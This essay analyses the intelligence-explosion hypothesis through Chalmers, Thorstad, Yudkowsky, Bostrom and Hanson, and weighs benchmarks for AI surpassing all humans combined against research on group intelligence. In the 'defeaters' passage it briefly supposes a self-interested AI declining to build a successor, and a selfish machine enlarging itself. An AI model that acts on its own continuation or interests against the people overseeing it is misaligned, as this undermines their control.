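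The explosion depends on the third premise. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers. Under the thesis, it can build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn. After 49 generations, the latest system is over 100 times as intelligent as the original makers. But if each gain is only half the one before, so that 10 per cent leads to 5 and then to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. There is then no explosion, even though every machine is better than its maker, as Good's fifth step requires.

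Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their abilities seems small, he argues, but one helped to create the computer and the other created nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the comparison considers only the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, he argues, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support, though they do not show that it is false.

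Chalmers partly answers the second criticism, because his argument does not depend on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as skill in science. Programming ability could then grow explosively even if no single quantity called intelligence exists. Whether scientific skill would rise with it is a separate question, though Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for scientific skill than for happiness.

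Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", anything that stops a system from using its ability to create better systems. A war might destroy the laboratories, energy might run short, governments might forbid the research, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor because doing so was against its own interests. Good had foreseen this last case in 1962, and proposed letting a selfish machine enlarge itself instead of replacing it. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He avoids defining a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion trivially true.

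### When improvement speeds up and when it fades

Chalmers's generations have no fixed length, so a separate argument is needed to show that they would come quickly. One such argument, which he calls the speed explosion, doesn't require the AI systems to become more intelligent. It supposes that they design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

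*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats both speed and cleverness as investments. An AI can put its work into more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, all of which let it do more work, and the return on that investment is what matters. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the example distinguishes how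 much further improvement each improvement produces from how long that takes, and both matter for AI as well.

A better algorithm can go into use quickly, whereas a better chip may need a new factory. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore distinguishes several feedback loops by which AI systems could help to build more capable ones. Models of an explosion driven only by software hold the stock of chips fixed. The return in these models is the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Capability here means the amount of research a system can do in a year on the same chips.

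Suppose that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year. The second doubling requires twice as much new research as the first, and the third requires four times as much. Each improved system starts work when the round of research that produced it ends.

| Round | New research needed | Length with a return of 2 | Capability afterwards | Length with a return of ½ | Capability afterwards |
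|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 4 | 12 months | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 months | 16 | 17 months | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 months | 64 | 24 months | 2.8 |

With a return of 2, capability quadruples in each round while the research needed only doubles, so every round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, which makes this a finite-time blow-up. With a return of one half, the research needed outgrows the capability to do it. Progress never quite stops, but the tenth round takes more than 22 years. If the return is exactly 1, every round takes a year and growth is exponential. (In the blow-up equation dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), e is 1 − 1/r, where r is the return, so e is above zero exactly when r is above 1.)

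In one future Yudkowsky describes, the "intelligence fizzle", most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in w units of work gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. Engineers could build a machine equal to von Neumann and find it not worth the cost, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

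In the "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Robin Hanson, no single AI matters much compared with the world economy. The improvement comes from civilisation as a whole, and AI gradually shortens the time the economy takes to double, perhaps to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky himself expects an explosion, and he cites human evolution as evidence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not become exponentially harder to produce on the way to ours. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make comparable improvements to itself. He acknowledges that this summary of evolution is very oversimplified. It also covers only minds up to the human level,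 while an explosion depends on what happens above that level.

### The crossover

The table starts too late, because people will do most of the work on AI at first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

His model, as Thorstad sets it out, makes the rate of improvement equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In Bostrom's main example, outsiders' effort stays constant, the system's own effort rises with its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to that intelligence. If I is the system's intelligence, measured so that it equals 1 at the crossover, this gives

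dI/dt = a·(1 + I)·I,

where a is a constant. The 1 in the bracket is the outsiders' effort and the I beside it is the system's own. Long before the crossover the second term hardly counts, and a is set so that intelligence doubles about every 18 months. From the crossover onwards it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before the 18-month mark, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Without the system's own contribution, those 18 months would have brought a single doubling.

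The system's contribution is already growing beforehand, so nothing jumps at the crossover. The crossover also does not guarantee an explosion. If recalcitrance rose with the square of intelligence instead of falling, the system would still come to do nearly all of the work, but its progress would slow down. A measured rise in AI's share of AI research can therefore show that the crossover is approaching, but it is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

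The crossover is also harder to locate than the equation implies, because the equation adds human and machine effort together. If people choose which experiments to run and AI systems write all the code, each might achieve almost nothing without the other. In that case, the question of which contributes more has no answer.

Bostrom suggests several reasons recalcitrance could be low, including that a system might improve greatly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. His reply works well if the machine has to surpass humanity as a whole, but less well if it has to surpass individuals, since no person has read more than a tiny fraction of the books.

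### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that its growth would keep accelerating long enough to produce a singularity. He thinks such sustained acceleration is so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could support it.

How implausible an intelligence explosion is depends on how fast it has to be, and Thorstad and Chalmers disagree partly about that. An intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty. Thorstad doubts that this is fast enough, but it might well satisfy Chalmers, who asks only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+. Thorstad would still have reason to object, because even twenty years of steady doubling is a strong assumption.

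His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going increased eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the shortage is of good ideas rather than of researchers.

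The return condition already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In the table, each round needs twice as much research as the last, and growth with a return of 2 still explodes because the supply of research grows faster. In Thorstad's figures for Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while yearly research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings. If total research grew at the same steady rate as yearly effort, the return was about 5. Progress would therefore have exploded if the number of chip researchers had grown in step with the number of transistors, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

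The same arithmetic weakens one of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom. Thorstad takes the eighteenfold increase in research effort per doubling to show that recalcitrance has risen. But Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean the effort per unit of progress, and adding one more transistor to a chip took far less research in 2014 than in 1971.

Drug discovery, on the other hand, fails the test, because doubling all past spending brought much less than a doubling in the number of drugs. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI research is more like chip-making or drug discovery, and the general observation that ideas get harder to find does not settle that. Returns are harder to measure in software than in either field because there is no obvious output to count.

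Transistors also do no research by themselves, and Thorstad objects that added computing power brings weak returns. He cites Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved linearly at best. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

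Progress can appear as a straight line partly because of the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers concedes the general point that growth may be explosive on one measure of intelligence and gradual on another. However, the choice of scale does not explain the straight line in weather forecasts.

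A better reply is that intelligence need not rise in proportion to computing. If chip research has a return of 5, the loop as a whole will have a return above 1 as long as research ability more than doubles with every 32-fold increase in transistors. Weather forecasts and Go ratings do not measure research ability, so they do not show whether machines meet this much weaker condition. Better algorithms would add to the return without requiring more transistors.

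Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks, which limit research much as Jones's "weak links" limit output. If an AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. The remaining tenth might be mining, building chip factories or generating power. Working on software alone avoids some of these delays, but testing new algorithms takes computing time, so a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips could not run a hundred times as many experiments.

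Yudkowsky partly answers this by remarking that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium bricks, will look for ways around whatever holds it back. It might design smaller experiments, or learn more from each. That is a reason to doubt that today's bottlenecks are permanent, but it doesn't show that every bottleneck can be avoided. A limit like the one in Thorstad's example would rule out a blow-up but still allow enormous change, since research at ten times the usual speed would fit a decade's progress into a year.

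His remaining objection concerns physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth, and that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of something. He replies that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit of possible intelligence, and that the loop only has to continue until it reaches superintelligence. This answers the objection from the laws of physics, which are the same for brains and machines, but it is a weaker answer to shortages of energy and money, which could halt the process at any level, including one only slightly above our own.

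Thorstad's case is strongest against the claim that an explosion is likely simply because machines will one day design machines. That claim requires the return to stay above 1 over many rounds, and neither Good nor Chalmers gives much evidence that it would. But most of his objections show that growth must eventually slow, and an explosion could produce machines far more intelligent than humans before then.

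### Before or after AI overtakes humanity

On this definition, the explosion may come well before AI surpasses all humans combined, or even any one human in general ability, because a system that was good only at AI research might start it. Chalmers notes that a system far below human level could also start it if it had the right ability to improve itself, although he knows of no clear example.

AI could also surpass all humans combined before any intelligence explosion. Suppose that the return is 0.9 and that AI does all of the research, with a first round of one year as before. Each round takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so improvement is fading by definition. The system still becomes nearly a thousand times more capable in about 16 years, compared with ten years at a return of 1 and about seven at 1.1. If a thousandfold gain were enough to surpass all humans combined, AI would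 do so without an explosion, while its progress was slowing down.

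## The singularity as AI surpassing all humans combined

Elon Musk predicted when AI would surpass all humans combined in a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, in Davos on 22 January 2026. Fink asked what success with AI would look like in 10 or 20 years. Musk replied that he didn't know what would happen in ten, but that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. By 2030 or 2031, he said, it would probably be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" (World Economic Forum, 2026). He didn't say whether an intelligence explosion would bring this about.

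Musk therefore treats the individual and combined thresholds as separate events, three to five years apart. He gave no test for either. "Smarter" might mean that AI scores higher in examinations, produces more useful inventions in a year, or would win if all of humanity worked against it. There is no reason to expect these to happen at the same time.

The trade news site PPC Land described the timetable Musk gave in Davos as faster than earlier industry forecasts, but both of its dates were later than those he had given before. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. That December he kept the end of 2025 for the first event and suggested 2027 or 2028 for the second. He had never said how anyone would recognise either event, so the only sign that his 2025 forecast had failed was that he repeated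 it with a later date.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition and Kurzweil's date of 2045 also depend on a comparison with humanity as a whole, whereas Good's argument needs only a machine that is better than any single designer. Anyone who prefers the stricter standard has to explain why the comparison should include the rest of humanity.

### Civilisation as the unit of progress

The best explanation for comparing AI with all humans combined is that no individual drives technical progress alone. Making a computer chip takes miners, chemists, optical engineers and programmers, most of whom know little of one another's work, and all of them rely on knowledge from earlier generations. A machine that surpasses the best chip designer has surpassed only one contributor to this process.

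Robin Hanson argued along these lines when he debated Yudkowsky on their blogs in late 2008, an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asks the reader to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the same tools further, and keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He names the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the person who came closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had heard of them.

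Hanson thinks that if a small group with the right ideas could get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds, or a single AI mind, should do any better.

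One case is little proof, especially when the tools improved but the brains using them did not. In his comments on the debate, Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure partly to how slowly his team's output fed back into its own abilities. But Hanson also has wider evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points to research finding that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. This affects the choice of benchmark, because if progress comes from many small improvements, a superhuman mind has to match the output of many people, whereas it might supply every advance by itself if progress came mainly from rare flashes of genius.

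François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, reached a similar conclusion from the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky quotes Chollet's 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, passage by passage, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In his example, a highly gifted child born 10,000 years ago had a brain as good as a modern one but few of these resources. The child would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

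Chollet infers from this that civilisation will create superhuman AI, though no individual could. He argues that this AI, developed by billions of people over centuries, would likewise be unable to design a smarter AI on its own. It would be one more contributor to civilisation, which would go on improving AI much as before.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in a 2021 *New Yorker* article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but only "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the article, quotes this claim and mostly endorses it. One of Chiang's examples is the change from Roman to Arabic numerals, which makes multiplication far easier without making anyone more intelligent. Everyone who inherits the notation benefits, including people who go on to invent things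 its inventors could not have imagined.

These arguments make Good's argument harder to accept, because his machine might have to replace the suppliers, teachers and textbooks behind its designers as well as the designers themselves. They are much weaker support for the claim that AI must surpass civilisation before it can transform it, because a machine can read the same textbooks and order parts from the same suppliers. Newton changed what seventeenth-century Europe could do without having to outperform all of it. The combined threshold is better understood as the point at which progress could continue without people, and AI might enormously speed up progress long before then.

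### Copies, and the few who do the research

Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's argument depends on an undefended premise that no single agent can get much further on any problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. Chess computers were already counterexamples, and so was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. Yudkowsky asks what, if anything, makes designing AI different from playing Go.

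One plausible answer is that Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play a whole game in moments and learn at once who won, while someone who designs a drug or a chip has to wait for a trial or for a factory to make it. Yudkowsky's examples therefore refute the general premise but not a narrower one about technology, which is the one Chollet needs.

Yudkowsky's other example is the match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech conveys so little information between them. That is a fair conclusion about chess, where every move depends on the whole position and a team can hardly divide the work. It is less convincing for work that can be divided, such as building aircraft, where one team can make the wings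 and another the engines.

Copying is a stronger reply, because it explains how AI might match a crowd. People cannot copy their knowledge into one another. As Yudkowsky puts it, every newborn has to start from scratch, and as science grows, each generation takes longer to learn it. But a developer can duplicate a trained AI system with everything it has learned. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds that identical copies can pool their learning. Training makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network, and copies that have had different experiences can average their adjustments and all adopt the result. If a thousand copies each spent a year on a different subject, each might end the year with some of the benefit of a thousand years of study.

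Copies of an AI system may be able to learn only some of what they need from one another's experience. Genewein and colleagues warn that a system which watches a record of another's decisions may lack the information it needs to learn how to make them. But copies may become plentiful. The report estimates that cheaper hardware, rising investment and better algorithms together increase the effective supply of computing about tenfold each year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. The number would be lower if more capable systems each needed much more computing.

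Another reply is that most of humanity does no research. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, little more than one person in a thousand. An AI workforce might have to match only those researchers to take over the growth of knowledge, or only a few thousand people to take it over in a particular field. Other people support the researchers by growing their food and generating their electricity, but they could support machines too.

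Chiang had considered this reply and was not persuaded. He wrote that only one person in several thousand can earn a physics doctorate, so developers might have to create several thousand human-level machines to get one good physicist. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, drew its scientists from the combined populations of the United States and Europe. Developers might therefore need nearly eight billion machines to produce as much innovation as the whole human race.

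This argument would be good if machines, like people, differed at random and nobody could copy the best. Humanity needs a large population partly because it has no other way to find rare talent. A developer with one machine as capable as a first-rate physicist can make a million copies without making any mediocre ones. But the copies would share blind spots, and a field may owe some of its progress to people who were wrong in different ways. Training the copies on different problems would restore some variety, but nobody knows how much science needs.

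The level of capability AI needs to take over research is therefore probably far below that of all humanity combined, though above that of any individual. How far below depends on how much thinking alike limits what a group of near-identical AIs can achieve.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

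A mind would have trouble passing the combined threshold through speed alone. If it ran a million times faster than ours, it would do a million years of thinking in a year, which is only about a ninth of what the world's researchers do in that time, if such years can be added up at all. It would have a great advantage on problems that require one long chain of reasoning, because a group cannot solve these faster by dividing the work. But it would spend much of its time waiting for experiments. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers sped up a thousandfold, with computers but no new laboratory results, might make progress only 50 times as fast. Speed also would not help with problems that no human mind could solve in any amount of time.

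If "any current cognitive system" includes humanity with its universities and firms, a collective superintelligence passes the threshold almost by definition. Bostrom's example is "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 living geniuses. None is more intelligent than the best human, but together they would far outperform our civilisation. This is also the form of superintelligence that copying makes easiest to build, though 700,000 copies of one Einstein would be less varied than Bostrom's geniuses.

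A single machine with higher-quality intelligence than ours might be enough for some problems. No number of chimpanzees could work out calculus together, and some discoveries may be similarly beyond humans. Bostrom therefore suggests that quality superintelligence could be the most capable form. But humanity also does a huge amount of ordinary mental work at the same time, such as diagnosing patients and checking accounts. A brilliant machine that could attend to only one thing at a time would fall far behind on this work, even though it would outclass us in mathematics. To surpass humanity on everything, it would also need speed or copies.

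Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective or quality) could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting which kind of system would be first to surpass all humans combined. Existing AI systems already mix elements of these forms, since companies usually run many copies of a model, often faster than a person could work.

### Between one person and everyone

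Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described such a mixture in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer.

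Amodei's benchmark is well above the individual threshold. It falls short of the combined one, but by how much is less clear than the word "country" suggests. At his lowest figures, a million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking every year, which in hours of work is slightly more than all the world's researchers do. Amodei still expects experiments, missing data, laws and human institutions to slow the copies down, and guesses that they would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

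Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group comparable in size to an entire specialised field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 person-years of work in that decade, which Amodei's "country of geniuses" could put in within about 11 days. This comparison covers only the amount of work, not its quality, but it shows how far apart two "intermediate" benchmarks can be.

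The experts in this imagined group have only the technology of 2010. This condition deals with a flaw in comparing AI with humanity: people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of their tools. If people may use the AI, they can give it the problem and accept its answer, so humanity with AI should never do worse than the AI alone. AI could then match humanity but never surpass it, however powerful it became. Anyone who says that AI will be smarter than all humans combined must therefore mean humans without that AI, and should say which other tools those humans have, which Musk did not do.

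Setting the threshold at a single research field also has practical advantages. An AI that outdid everyone who works on vaccines would change medicine even if it had not surpassed the world's novelists and farmers. Historical comparisons are also possible, because many fields have a record of what thousands of researchers found over a decade, whereas there is no comparable record of what eight billion people could do if they all worked on one thing.

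However, a threshold of 30,000 experts or a million geniuses is arbitrary in a way that one person or all of humanity is not. A company that wanted to announce superintelligence, or to deny it, could choose a number to suit. This matters little to Genewein and colleagues, who treat intelligence as a continuum and want only a clear gap between human-level AI and what comes later. Their approach is reasonable for studying how AI might develop, but less so for deciding whether a particular event has taken place.

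### An explosion made of many minds

All these benchmarks treat AI and people as separate sides. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say they think this is the wrong picture. They expect an intelligence explosion, but consider the usual idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike powers "almost certainly wrong".

Their main argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together rather than from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on what their ancestors knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in that respect the system was more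 intelligent than he was. On this view, the phrase "human scale" is unclear because human intelligence was already collective.

They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In those steps, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced something like a debate between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The pattern also grows when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

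Evans and colleagues envision AI agents that split into copies, divide a problem among themselves and combine their results, while people direct some agents and work alongside others. Eight billion humans would interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and intelligence would grow "like a city". They conclude that policies against a single runaway mind are aimed at a technology that may never exist.

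The history supports them less than it seems to. Human intelligence had to grow through social organisation because people could not enlarge their brains or copy what was in them. Machines can do both, so the pattern need not continue. The experiments can also be read as evidence that a single system can have the benefits of a society inside it, since one network wrote both sides of each debate. Yudkowsky made a related point in reply to Chollet, that it hardly matters whether a machine is one agent or a hundred, provided that from outside it seems to pursue its goals coherently. A well-coordinated group of AI agents could surpass humanity just as a single mind could.

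Their forecast of mixed groups is more plausible, and it raises the same difficulty for the combined threshold as Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. One could still ask how much worse a mixed laboratory would do without its agents, or without its scientists. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, in which AI is superintelligent once it does as well alone as with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because it might be much harder to meet and partly because it invites the mistake of thinking people would have no role left. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having.

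## Whether the intelligence of all humans can be added up

Anyone who says that AI will be smarter than all humans combined assumes that such a combined intelligence exists. That assumption is questionable because intelligence doesn't add up the way weight does. Two people together may solve a problem that neither could solve alone, or they may argue until they abandon a correct answer that one of them already had.

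IQ scores cannot supply a figure for humanity's combined intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on measuring machine intelligence, points out that an IQ always describes a person's performance relative to a larger group, and that testers scale the results so that the average is 100. Adding the scores of two average people gives 200, which would be a prodigy's score and does not measure what the pair can do. Humanity would average 100 in any century, however much it had learned, because testers reset the scale.

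### Four rules for combining people

There are at least four ways to turn the abilities of many people into one score:

1. **The sum of individual scores.** Everyone takes the test alone, and an examiner adds up the results.
2. **The best individual on each task.** Humanity's score on a task is the score of whoever does it best.
3. **The output of people as now organised.** Humanity's score is whatever people achieve with their existing firms, universities and habits.
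4. **The output of people ideally organised.** Humanity's score is what the same people would achieve if they worked together as well as they possibly could.

Suppose humanity consists of Ada, Ben and Carla, and there are three tests of 100 problems each. One test consists of bridge problems, each of which requires knowledge of mathematics, materials and costs, so nobody working alone does well on it. The scores are invented.

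| | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Bridge design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Carla | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Sum of individual scores | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| Best individual | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| As now organised | 50 | 65 | 45 |
| Ideally organised | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| AI | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The AI beats the best individual on all three tests. It beats the group as now organised on every test except bridge design, which is the only test where it beats the sum of individual scores. It loses to the ideally organised group on all three. Its maker could therefore claim that it had surpassed humanity, and a rival could deny it, using the same accurate scores.

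In mathematics, the group as now organised does worse than Ada alone, perhaps because Ben and Carla sometimes outvote her when she is right. In bridge design, the group solves more problems than the sum of its members' separate scores. The standard terms for these effects are "process loss", the harm that working together can do, and "synergy", a result greater than the sum of its parts (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*).

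Adding up individual scores is the most literal reading of "all humans combined", but it is the worst of the four rules because it counts a problem again for each person who solves it. If eight billion people averaged 10 points on a test of 100 problems, their sum would be 80 billion, while an AI that solved every problem would score only 100. The rule makes sense only for work that people can divide up and count, such as pages translated in a day.

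Using the best individual on each task avoids this absurdity, but it turns the combined threshold back into a strict version of the individual one. Teamwork doesn't affect the score, so a world in which scientists never spoke to one another would score as well as ours if its best people were as good.

The output of people as now organised could in principle be measured, because it already exists. However, it depends on what people happen to be working on. An AI might surpass humanity at classifying beetles only because very few people are paid to do it. A war that closed the universities would also lower human output, so AI could cross the threshold without improving.

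The ideal rule is closest to what "smarter than all of humanity" seems to mean, because it depends on what people could do rather than on what they are paid to do. But nobody can observe ideal organisation. A real group's performance shows only the minimum its members could achieve, since they might have done more if they had been better organised. Finding the best arrangement is also difficult, and people have been working on it for as long as they have had courts, markets and schools.

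### What experiments on small groups found

The choice of rule would matter less if a group's ability followed simply from the abilities of its members. Psychologists have tested this in small groups, using a method borrowed from research on individuals. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise this pattern as a single "general factor", which usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

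Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* whether groups have a general factor too. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer.

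Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. A group's score on the main factor also predicted how well it played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second study, which had 152 groups and a wider range of tasks, a similar main factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation.

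Members' own intelligence mattered little. Across both studies, the group factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation each explains, about 2 and 4 per cent. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation. If these results hold in general, neither the sum of members' scores nor the highest score is a good predictor of what a group can do.

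Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these findings. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe their attempt in *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017). They gave four tasks to 91 people working alone and found the general factor usually seen in individuals. They gave the same tasks to 324 people in 86 groups communicating by text chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no general factor appeared. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the original factor reflects skill at working face to face. That explanation is doubtful, because Woolley and other colleagues had found a general factor in text-chat groups too.

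Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies and found a group intelligence factor, but the members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed the experiments up to 2019 and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed partly or completely. Across eight pooled samples, the factor's correlation with performance on a separate task was 0.26, half the figure from the original draughts games. In a smaller set of studies, members' average IQ had almost no correlation with group performance (0.06), although three earlier meta-analyses had put that correlation at 0.28.

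The failures to find a general factor don't settle the question either. The independent teams gave their groups three to five tasks, while most of the other studies used six or more, and a general factor is harder to detect with fewer tasks. Rowe and colleagues also estimate that about 80 per cent of all the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

The strongest evidence for the factor appeared the same year. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together predicted it best and individual skill came second, so skill matters more than the 2010 paper implied. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the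 same team. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since reanalysed the 22 studies and now favour a model with three factors arranged in a hierarchy. Both sides therefore accept that group ability has several parts, but they still disagree about how much those parts have in common.

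Even if the group factor were undisputed, it would not provide a score for humanity. Factor analysis works on differences between groups, so it cannot be applied to humanity as a single group. The resulting scores are also relative, like IQ, and rank the tested groups against each other. Results from groups of two to six people are also weak evidence about eight billion people, most of whom will never communicate with each other.

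### One player against fifty thousand

Yudkowsky used Kasparov's match against the internet as evidence that human brains combine badly. In the match, which began on 21 June 1999, Kasparov played White and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on Black's replies. Each pair of moves took two days, so voters had time to discuss the position on a bulletin board and read recommendations from four teenage chess stars. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

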